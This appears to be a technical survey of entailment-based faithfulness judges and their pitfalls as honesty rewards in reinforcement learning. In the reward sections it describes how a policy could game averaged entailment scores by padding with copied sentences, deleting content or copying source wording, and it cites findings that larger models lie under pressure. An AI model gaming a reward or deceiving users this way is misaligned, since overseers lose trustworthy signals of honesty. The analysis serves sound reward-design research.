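# Entailment-Based Faithfulness Metrics and Their Lessons for Honesty Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

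## What entailment judges measure, and how a reward uses them

An entailment judge is a model that decides whether a source text supports a statement. The term comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards a statement (the hypothesis). In the late 2010s, researchers working on automatic summarization began using NLI models to check whether a source text supported its summary. Developers now also use entailment judges, from small classifiers to large language models given written instructions, to score a language model's answers during training. The score serves as a reward, so training pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly.

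Take as the source a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used it to instruct the crowdworkers who built their collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each caption a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. An NLI model trained on such pairs returns three probabilities that add up to one. For the sample captions in the instructions, the output would look roughly like this (the numbers are invented):

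| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test set for negated sentences, gives the usual strict definitions of the labels: if the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradicted one must be false, and a neutral one could be either. In practice, annotators apply the labels more loosely. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to rely on the caption and on "what you know about the world", so the labels also reflect a good deal of common sense. The labels also depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe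 the same sinking, and is neutral otherwise.

People disagree about these labels too. When Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, all five labels matched in only 58% of cases, though at least three matched in 98%. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label, which complicates judging faithfulness because a detail that a model adds to its source is usually neutral.

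To turn the three numbers into a verdict, most users keep only the entailment probability and set a threshold. Any claim that scores below it counts as unsupported, so the claims about the puppies and the couch get the same label, although the source contradicts only the one about the couch. A prompted language model does the same job but answers in words or with a grade instead of probabilities.

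### Groundedness, factuality and honesty

A claim is grounded if the supplied source supports it. The summarization literature calls this property faithfulness or factual consistency. For example, if a news report places an earthquake north of Lucca, the claim "An earthquake struck near Lucca" is grounded.

Factuality is truth about the world, whatever the source contains. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a summary detail that is factual but not grounded in the source. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without mentioning the year of the election. The journalist's summary and one model's summary both add "2016", which is correct but not supported by anything in the article. A summary can also be grounded but false, for example when it copies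 a misprinted date from the source.

Researchers disagree about whether a judge should penalize a summary for adding a true detail that the source doesn't state, such as "2016". *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), which adapted NLI models to whole documents, treats such a summary as accurate but inconsistent, and its benchmark counts inconsistency as an error. Maynez and colleagues accept added background knowledge as long as it is true. Neither position is a mistake, because a medical record summary and a sports report call for different rules. Anyone who turns a judge into a reward has to choose between them.

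A speaker is honest if they assert only what they believe and don't try to create false beliefs in others. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) made this testable for language models by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided the answer stays consistent across related questions. One of the benchmark's propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model lies if it gives that figure when a user asks plainly but writes that the rate was below 5% when drafting a press statement for a client who wants good news. A model that had the figure wrong all along and repeated it in the press statement would be inaccurate but honest.

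Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so the larger models of that period tended to know more but also lie more under pressure. An entailment judge receives a source and a statement, but no information about what the model that wrote the statement believes, so a supported answer can still be dishonest.

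### Why summaries became the testing ground

Summarization was the obvious task on which to try out entailment judges, because a summary can be checked against its source document, while checking an open-ended answer requires finding evidence first.

Older extractive summarizers copied sentences from the source, but the abstractive neural summarizers of the late 2010s wrote fluent new sentences and often added details that the source lacked. ROUGE, the standard score of the time, counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary, so it barely detects such errors. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, point out that "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and its negation share nearly all their words. In their example about the quake near Lucca, the faulty summary moves the quake to central Italy, which contradicts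 the article, and adds seven deaths, which they class as neutral. According to the article, there were no immediate reports of injuries, so a stricter reader might call the deaths a contradiction too.

To measure how common the problem was, Maynez and colleagues collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems, along with the sentence that each article's journalist had written. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the 2,500 summaries. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained words that all three had marked. So did 77% of the journalists' sentences, because the dataset uses each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article leaves out. The systems were small models from 2020, and the task required unusually short summaries. Huang and colleagues reported rates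 of up to 30% in other studies from those years.

Another result strongly supported using groundedness as a stand-in for truth. When annotators checked the unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and web search, they found that more than 90% of the added material was wrong, so a judge that flagged every addition would rarely have flagged a true one. But of the systems they assessed, the one with the most language-model pretraining also had the largest share of true statements among its additions. This suggests that groundedness becomes a worse stand-in for truth as models gain factual knowledge.

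Maynez and colleagues then compared automatic scores with the human labels. The entailment probability from an off-the-shelf NLI classifier was the best measure available, but still a rough one. Its rank correlation was 0.43 with faithfulness and only 0.26 with factuality. ROUGE and a related measure of word similarity had correlations below 0.20 with faithfulness.

### Human labels and balanced accuracy

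Every measure of a judge's quality depends on human labels, which researchers collect in different ways. In most datasets, three annotators read the source and the summary and mark errors or give a grade. Laban and colleagues combined six datasets and had to reconcile their rules. In one, a summary counted as consistent only if all annotators gave it five out of five; in another, a majority had to find no error. In a third, the dataset's creators labelled the summaries themselves after crowdworkers disagreed too much, and a fourth had a single annotator per summary. Laban and colleagues also cite work in which high agreement required as many as eight annotators. When a judge's verdict differs from a human label, the label is sometimes wrong.

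The six datasets are lopsided as well, with between 6% and 91% of their summaries consistent. Plain accuracy misleads on data like these, so Laban and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent texts and its accuracy on inconsistent ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (consistent texts passed ÷ all consistent texts + inconsistent texts flagged ÷ all inconsistent texts)

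Suppose a test set has 906 consistent summaries and 94 inconsistent ones, roughly the proportions in one of the six datasets. A useless judge that passes every summary is right 90.6% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) ÷ 2, or 50%, the same as guessing. A second judge passes 770 of the consistent summaries (85%) and flags 66 of the inconsistent ones (70%). Its plain accuracy is lower, at 83.6%, but its balanced accuracy is 77.6%, which correctly ranks it above the first judge.

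The average hides which kind of error a judge makes more often. A judge that passes 95% of consistent texts and flags 55% of inconsistent ones scores 75%, and so does a judge that passes 55% and flags 95%. The difference may not matter much for ranking summarizers, but the first judge is far more dangerous as a reward because it rewards 45% of inconsistent texts.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning on text, the model being trained is called the policy. It samples an answer to a prompt from a dataset, and a judge scores the answer. The whole answer counts as one action and usually gets one score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses how much this differs from the classic setting, where a robot acts step by step. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new samples.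 *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this method to summaries, with a model of human preferences as the judge. An entailment judge can replace that model without any other change.

Developers rarely maximize the score alone. The usual objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, is to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here x is the prompt, including any source document, and y is the answer that the policy samples. The reward r(x,y) is the judge's score for that answer, and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The reference is a frozen copy of the model, normally from just before this training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over sampled answers, of the answer's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference.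 The constant β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. If the policy gives an answer a probability of 0.2 and the reference gave it 0.02, the difference in natural logarithms is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from that answer's reward.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far, and according to Lambert it is still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text for which the judge's scores are informative, but it can't correct the judge's errors on ordinary text.

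Many more recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt. In the version given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This preserves only the ranking and relative spacing of rewards within the group, so rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same effect on the policy as rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92, even if the small gaps in the second group are only noise in the judge.

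### Metric and reward

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing a proxy reward leads to poor results on the true reward. They also found that hardly any useful proxy meets the strict condition for being safe, which is that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

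In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that a proxy looks good to its designer because it correlates with the true goal over the behaviour the designer has seen, which they call the behaviour of a base policy. For example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive in the usual way. Optimization then produces unusual behaviour, the correlation breaks, and the true reward can fall below its starting level. Laidlaw and colleagues count only such a fall as hacking, a narrower definition than the everyday sense above.

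The correlation of 0.43 and the balanced accuracies are measurements of this kind, taken on summaries from systems that had not been trained against the judge under test. Maynez and colleagues did apply light optimization pressure by using the entailment score to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, though ROUGE scores fell somewhat. They also warned that the score "can easily be gamed", because any document entails its own first sentence. Copying that sentence is ordinary behaviour for a summarizer, so a KL penalty would probably do little to discourage it.

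Pasunuru and Bansal included an entailment score in a summarizer's reward as early as 2018. Training with such a reward is very different from choosing among four finished summaries, because it involves thousands of updates, each of which makes high-scoring text more likely. The reward therefore scores text that its earlier scores have already shaped, whereas a metric scores text produced without regard to it. Researchers don't yet know how much of what they learned about judges as metrics holds when the judges are used as rewards, or whether a model that learns to write supported text learns anything about honesty.

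## Sentence-trained judges applied to whole documents

By 2019 the best NLI models came close to human accuracy on the standard sentence-pair test sets, but the first attempts to check summaries with them went badly. Researchers took several years to work out how much of the trouble came from the length of the texts and how much from the models.

### Two failures in 2019

Neural summarizers usually generate many candidate summaries of an article and output the most probable one. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried to pick a more accurate candidate by sorting the list according to entailment. Their score for a summary S of a document D was

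score(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max over d in D of N(d, sⱼ)

Here N(d, sⱼ) is the NLI model's probability that document sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ, and n is the number of sentences in the summary. The formula takes the maximum over document sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, then averages over summary sentences because each of them should have support.

In the main test, a summarizer's top-ranked summaries contained factual errors for 26 of 100 news articles. Falke and colleagues then used an NLI model named ESIM to rerank 100 candidates per article, and 29 of the new top-ranked summaries contained errors. Reranking had replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. A difference of three summaries could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that the score didn't help than that it did harm.

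A second test covered 107 other articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect summary among five candidates. The summarizer's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with the weakest of five NLI models raised that figure to 51.4%, while reranking with BERT, a newer language model fine-tuned on NLI data, lowered it to 28.0%. Falke and colleagues didn't yet have the BERT model when they ran the main test, so the best-known failure in this literature comes from a model that was already becoming outdated.

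Even BERT made errors that a human reader would spot at once. One article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection the day after he died. A candidate summary wrongly stated that the house "was built for inspection", and all five models gave this statement an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on words shared by the article and the summary, and that training on captions and other general text had prepared them poorly for news.

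In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues gave the judge a whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. They trained one BERT model on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from several genres, and another on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On 503 hand-labelled examples, the MNLI model reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5% and the FEVER model 52.1%. Later papers usually cite this result as 52%, barely better than guessing. Kryściński and colleagues had removed the neutral examples before training, which may have made the models worse at catching added details.

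Their own judge, FactCC, was the same BERT model, trained on about a million examples that they generated by rule from news articles. Consistent examples were article sentences, either unchanged or paraphrased by machine translation into another language and back. To make inconsistent examples, they negated a sentence or swapped a name, number or pronoun, for instance changing the amount of a lien from $12.6 million to $3.45 million. FactCC reached 74.2% on the hand-labelled examples.

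Kryściński and colleagues attributed the gap to FactCC's training data, which came from the right kind of text and contained the right kind of errors. They also argued against comparing single sentences with single sentences, because a summary sentence can combine several parts of an article, and an article sentence often contains a pronoun that only makes sense alongside the surrounding sentences. When Laban and colleagues tested a version of FactCC on six datasets, it scored 75.9% on the one that Kryściński and colleagues had built but only between 57.6% and 63.1% on the other five.

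### Splitting the document into sentences

Laban and colleagues offered a different diagnosis in *SUMMAC*. NLI models learn from pairs of single sentences, but a news article can have 50 sentences or more, and they blamed the earlier failures on this mismatch in granularity. In their main example, a four-sentence document supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. When an NLI model received the two texts whole, it returned an entailment probability of 0.91, so the unsupported sentence went unnoticed. When it scored each pair of sentences separately, it produced these entailment probabilities:

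| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler of the two judges takes the highest value in each column, which gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and averages them to get a summary score of 0.67. The low value in the last column also shows which sentence lacks support.

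Falke and colleagues had used the same formula two years earlier, so whole-document input can't explain their failure. A better explanation is that NLI models had since improved. Laban and colleagues ran the formula with one of the older models from Falke's experiment and got a balanced accuracy of 56.9% across their six datasets. With a large model trained on MNLI and on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia edits, they got 72.1%.

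A maximum depends on a single number, so one accidental high score among fifty low ones can make an unsupported sentence look supported. Laban and colleagues' second judge therefore uses the whole column, sorting its scores into equal-width bins and counting how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores lie below 0.2, one lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and one lies above 0.8. The third column becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small convolutional layer turns each list of counts into one number using a learned weight for each bin, and the judge averages these numbers over the summary. The real version has 50 bins, and 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples were enough to train it.

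The learned judge averaged 74.4% on the six datasets, five points more than the best earlier method, which generated questions and compared the answers found in the two texts. Its scores ranged from 62.7% on one dataset to 89.5% on the data from Kryściński and colleagues. Laban and colleagues also used labelled examples from each dataset to set a separate threshold for it, and a developer with a new kind of text has no such examples at first.

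To test their diagnosis, they repeated the experiment with texts cut into units of different sizes. Some of the resulting balanced accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Document unit | Summary unit | MNLI only, maximum and mean | MNLI only, learned | MNLI and VitaminC, maximum and mean | MNLI and VitaminC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
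| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Sentence | Whole text | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

For the model trained only on MNLI, accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 73.5% when each document sentence was paired with each summary sentence. Most of the gain came from using smaller units, since combining the pair scores with a plain maximum and mean already reached 71.2%. The learned layer added the remaining 2.3 points. Splitting the document but not the summary worked badly, because a single document sentence rarely supports an entire summary.

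The model trained on both datasets, however, scored 72.1% both on whole texts and after Laban and colleagues split everything into sentences and applied the maximum and mean. It improved only with the learned layer and with slightly larger units. Granularity was therefore a serious problem for judges trained on MNLI alone, but better training data removed most of that problem without any splitting.

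### What the average would reward

A policy rewarded with the maximum and mean would have several ways to raise its score. Laban and colleagues note that deleting the unsupported third sentence in the example above raises the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.985. That is the right outcome if the sentence was invented. But the formula has no term for what a summary leaves out, so deleting a correct and important sentence would raise the score just as much whenever the judge failed to find support for it.

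The policy could also keep the invented statement and dilute it with supported ones, a case the paper doesn't work out. Suppose the summary gains three sentences copied from the document, and the judge scores each at 0.98. The new score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04 + 3 × 0.98) ÷ 6, or about 0.83. The summary has recovered about half of the lost score while still containing the same unsupported statement. Padding of this kind has led to wrong judgments in experiments too.

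Taking the minimum instead of the mean would stop padding from raising the score, because the padded summary would stay at 0.04 (the paper doesn't make this calculation either). But it would also greatly increase the reward for deletion, since removing the third sentence would raise the score from 0.04 to 0.98 rather than from 0.67 to 0.985. And because a summary's score would be that of its lowest-scoring sentence, a single mistake by the judge could give an error-free summary a low score.

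### Units smaller than a sentence

A sentence can contain several facts, and a judge may overlook a wrong one among the right ones. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits summaries into atomic facts, short statements that mention no more than two or three people, places or other entities. It uses the lowest score among these facts as the summary's final score, which makes it a practical test of scoring by the minimum.

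FIZZ first replaces pronouns in the document and the summary with the names they refer to (coreference resolution). A language model then breaks each summary sentence into atomic facts. It sometimes adds facts of its own, such as "The mass is a noun" for a sentence about a mass that had risen above the sea, so an NLI model discards any fact that the summary doesn't entail. The same NLI model compares each remaining fact with every document sentence and keeps the highest entailment probability. If entailment isn't the most likely label even for the best match, FIZZ widens the window around that sentence to as many as three consecutive sentences and scores the fact again. The summary's score is the lowest score of any remaining fact.

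Each step corrects a weakness of single-sentence comparison. In one case, a correct fact about the footballer Chris Gunter scored 0.09 when the document called him only "he", and 0.83 after his name replaced the pronoun. On summaries from the strongest summarizers in their benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 71.0% for the full system. Accuracy fell to 69.3% without the wider window, 67.4% without the filter and 64.7% without atomic facts. The learned judge from *SUMMAC* scored 63.0% on the same summaries. Most of these figures have margins of error of two to four points, so atomic facts fairly clearly help, but it is unclear whether the wider window does.

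Resolving pronouns raised accuracy from 63.2% to 72.2% on longer summaries that stay close to the article's wording, but made almost no difference on highly condensed one-sentence summaries (66.4% before, 66.3% after). The one-sentence summaries gained more from the wider window, presumably because each draws on several parts of the article. FIZZ still cannot combine evidence that lies more than three sentences apart.

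Smaller units can also create errors. Yang and colleagues describe a summary sentence that their NLI model correctly judged to be supported. When the sentence was split into atomic facts, one of them, "The tweet was about a rocket landing", passed the filter but scored no higher than 0.33 against any document sentence. Because the lowest fact score determines the summary's score, the metric labeled a consistent summary inconsistent. The risk grows with the number of facts. If a judge passes 89% of supported facts and its errors are independent, ten supported facts all pass only 31% of the time. A reward that uses claim extraction is therefore subject to splitting errors as well as the judge's own.

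### Training judges on documents

The other remedy is to leave the text in larger pieces and train the judge on pairs of documents and claims, as FactCC had done with pairs generated by simple rules. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, drew on far more varied data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes its training and scoring. Zha and colleagues converted datasets from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection, fact verification and NLI, into 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim, and trained the language model RoBERTa to predict whether the two agree. To judge a long text, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (word pieces) and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages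 these scores. The source chunks are larger than in *SUMMAC*, but the aggregation is the same, so padding would raise an AlignScore average too.

Much of that training data turned out to be unnecessary. Many of the answers generated as wrong examples for AlignScore's question-answering data were correct, and some contexts were so long that the model cut off the supporting passage. Wang and colleagues removed such cases and retrained RoBERTa on about a tenth of the data. Its overall score across their benchmarks rose slightly, from 83.2 to 84.1.

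*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used a small amount of difficult data. It starts from a sentence in a language model's summary of a television discussion, which says that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. The sentence is partly wrong, and a judge can find the error only by checking each part against several lines of dialogue.

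Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce training examples with this structure. They split a human-written claim into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of these sentences, which supports the claim, and a matching negative example with one sentence left out. The two documents are so similar that a model can't use shared vocabulary to distinguish them. A second procedure removed sentences one at a time from real documents, and GPT-4 determined which facts still followed.

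The two procedures yielded 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset whose annotators wrote examples to fool existing models, and merged its neutral and contradiction labels into a single "unsupported" class. The best resulting judge has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. It reached that accuracy without first splitting sentences into atomic facts, which suggests that a judge can learn to check the parts of a sentence without that step. The synthetic documents were short, however, averaging fewer than 200 words.

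A prompted language model needs no special training, but it costs far more to run. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that one pass through the LLM-AggreFact benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4, compared with about $1 with a small judge. The comparison dates from 2024, but cost still matters when a judge has to score every claim in every sampled answer of a training run.

### How accurate judges are now

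Tang and colleagues released this benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, with MiniCheck, and it has since become the one most often used. It now combines eleven datasets of claims, nearly all written by language models, that human annotators checked against news articles, interviews, meeting transcripts, web pages or Wikipedia passages. The headline score is the average balanced accuracy across the eleven datasets. It isn't comparable with the 74.4% from *SUMMAC* because that figure comes from different data and from thresholds tuned to each dataset.

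Progress on the benchmark has been slow. In early 2025, *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reported 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 77.4% for a larger, seven-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck. That October, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, at 77.6%. By November 2026 the best published average was 79.45%, from nimble-v4-max, one of a new class of "decision models" that answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported 79.51% for a system that combines three models. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, and they estimate the score's margin of error at about one point, so the two are level.

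General-purpose models from the leading laboratories do about as well as the specialists. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a decision model, on the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8%, or 74.1% with a higher reasoning setting, and Jev scored 73.3%, which is a tie given margins of error of about five points. These scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, since Jev scores 78.7% on the full test set. GPT-6 Astra may be capable of a higher score, because the prompt asked only for a verdict and the model judged most claims without reasoning. The two models differed much more in price than in accuracy. At the rates Do Rosario and Atef measured, scoring a million claims would cost about $8,900 with GPT-6 Astra and $48 with Jev.

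An average near 80% is partly a verdict on the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 examples from fourteen benchmarks, including all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Before that they had discarded about 42% of the material because the claims couldn't be checked on their own. "This is not considered overpopulation", for example, doesn't reveal what "this" is. Of the examples that remained, they found 9.1% ambiguous and 6.7% mislabelled. After they removed the ambiguous ones and corrected the labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.0 to 86.0 and that of the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck from 73.4 to 81.2. (These are macro F1 scores, another measure that gives both classes equal weight.)

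The cleaned scores are probably somewhat too high. Seo and colleagues inspected an example only if at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label and the dissenting explanation passed other model-based checks for soundness. Wrong labels that matched all four models' answers stayed in the data and still counted as correct. A good judge's accuracy on clear cases is therefore probably above the leaderboard's 80%, but nobody has measured by how much.

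Accuracy also varies greatly by type of text. The leading judges reach about 90% on claims taken from step-by-step reasoning, and about 60% on answers to questions written by experts in specialist fields. On short pairs of a claim and its evidence, even an ordinary NLI model can match a prompted multimodal model. In *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026), each agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 such pairs.

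The old granularity problem still appears in one of the eleven datasets, which consists of news summaries averaging about three sentences. Its annotators labelled only whole summaries, so judges normally score each summary as a single claim. The six judges with the best overall averages reach only 64% to 68% on this dataset. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which checks the parts of each summary separately, scores 76%. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, given each summary whole, caught 21. These counts are small, and the labels are doubtful. In the sample that Seo and colleagues cleaned, the number of unsupported summaries from this dataset fell from 47 to 21. Still, the result is consistent with the example from *SUMMAC*, in which a model gave 0.91 to a summary with one unsupported sentence.

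On another dataset, made up of Wikipedia sentences and the sources they cite, checking the parts separately made the system reject more supported claims. It passed only 71% of them, compared with 88% for the same component model. Many of the rejected claims were fair paraphrases or lacked support only for a trivial detail, much like the sentence about the rocket tweet.

Some judges are also much more lenient than others. In Hobbs and Hinson's three-model system, the two decision models each passed about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 66% of the unsupported ones. Do Rosario and Atef found a similar contrast between the two judges that tied, with GPT-6 Astra letting through 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev 23%.

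Suppose a policy writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. A judge with the decision models' error rates would catch about 66 of the unsupported claims. It would also reject about 99 of the 900 supported claims, so three out of five penalties would fall on supported claims. The third model in the system, a general-purpose one, was stricter. It would catch about 80 of the unsupported claims but would also reject about 180 supported ones. The share of penalties that fall on supported claims grows as a policy's errors become rarer.

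These mistakes also depend on how closely a claim's wording matches the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their word pairs that also appear in the source. In summaries and long answers, the five judges they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely matched the source's wording, and they often rejected supported claims that used different words. Close wording had also misled the NLI models of 2019 on the faulty sentence about Malcolm Fraser's house, which repeated the article almost word for word. A policy trained against such a judge would get more reward for copying the source than for paraphrasing it, even accurately.

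## Judging against long sources

Researchers developed most of these judges on short texts. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) gives average article lengths of about 360 and 520 tokens for the two main news collections. Contracts often have 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, and some regulatory filings exceed 100,000. Sources this long cause three problems.

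A source may be too long to fit into the judge's input. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, built a test set of 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports averaging 17,500 tokens, and inserted unsupported statements into half of the answers. A judge with an 8,000-token limit had to truncate its input in 95% of cases and caught only 6% of the unsupported material. Their own judge, which reads up to 32,000 tokens, caught 55%. The 8,000-token judge passed nearly everything, so using it as a reward would have encouraged invention.

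The evidence for a single summary sentence may also be spread across the source, because summarizers often merge facts from different source sentences into one (sentence fusion). To measure this, Zhang and colleagues looked for the source sentences that together shared the most words with each summary sentence. Between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combined more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences were too far apart to fit into a window of five sentences. In GovReport, a collection of long US government reports, 64% of the fused source sentences lay in windows of 15 sentences or more, and in a set of chemistry papers 71% did. These figures are estimates, because shared words are only a rough guide to where a fact came from.

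Finally, irrelevant text makes entailment scores less reliable even when the whole source fits in the model's input. The premises in common NLI training sets average between 16 and 80 tokens, so a model trained on them sees few examples with much irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues used whole documents as premises, most faithful summary sentences got entailment scores close to zero. Their method probably exaggerates the effect, because it cuts a long document into pieces and averages the scores. If one piece out of five fully supports a sentence and the others are irrelevant, the sentence scores only about 0.2.

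### A separate premise for each sentence

Comparing single sentences, as in the *SUMMAC* matrix, removes irrelevant text but also separates evidence that belongs together. Zhang and colleagues designed InFusE to pair each summary sentence with exactly the source sentences needed to check it.

An NLI model first compares the summary sentence with every source sentence in both directions. Using the summary sentence as the premise helps to find source sentences that support only part of it. InFusE ranks the source sentences by the sum of their two entailment scores. It then adds them to a premise one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and recalculates the NLI probabilities after each addition. While the neutral probability keeps falling, the added sentences are helping to show whether the source supports or contradicts the summary sentence. Once it stops falling, InFusE discards the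 last addition and uses the entailment probability from the remaining premise as the summary sentence's score.

In a second version, a language model first splits long summary sentences. One summary said that Lufthansa had launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article's opening sentence reports the legal challenge, but it scored only 0.37 on a rescaled measure as evidence for the whole summary sentence, lower than a source sentence about the number of passengers affected. It scored 7.81 as evidence for the first half alone. No source sentence scored above 1.74 for the second half, and the article never mentions 1,000 flights.

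Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50%. Across seven summarization tasks, InFusE averaged 65.8%, or 66.1% with splitting, compared with 63.8% using the single best source sentence and 58.7% using whole documents. These gains are modest, and scores varied widely between tasks. On government reports, InFusE scored 80.5%, compared with 79.2% using whole documents. On chemistry papers, it scored 54.1%, or 59.3% with splitting. Evidence is widely scattered in both collections, so scatter alone doesn't explain why the chemistry papers are so much harder. Zhang and colleagues suspect the chemistry vocabulary is the reason.

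The stopping rule can also end the search too early. If a claim needs three source sentences and the second adds little without the third, the neutral probability may stop falling before the evidence is complete.

### Larger chunks

In *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept more of the surrounding text. Their method, SCALE, divides the source into chunks of about 512 tokens and asks Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, whether each chunk implies the summary sentence. It turns the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" into a probability P and keeps the best result:

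score(s) = max over i of P(cᵢ, s)

Here s is the summary sentence and cᵢ is the i-th chunk.

SCALE was tested on summaries of 52 television scripts averaging about 6,100 tokens. The version built on Flan-T5-large reached a ROC-AUC of 76.1% in 1,991 seconds. The closest competitor, which generates questions and compares the answers, reached 73.5% and took six times as long. The learned judge from *SUMMAC* scored 50.9%, about what guessing would score (50%). A smaller version of SCALE reached 69.5% in 678 seconds.

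GPT-4 did better than any of them. Its macro F1 score was 78.0, against 73.9 for a larger SCALE model using the best possible threshold for the test data. But the GPT-4 run cost $102 and took about two hours, while that SCALE model took an hour and a half on local hardware.

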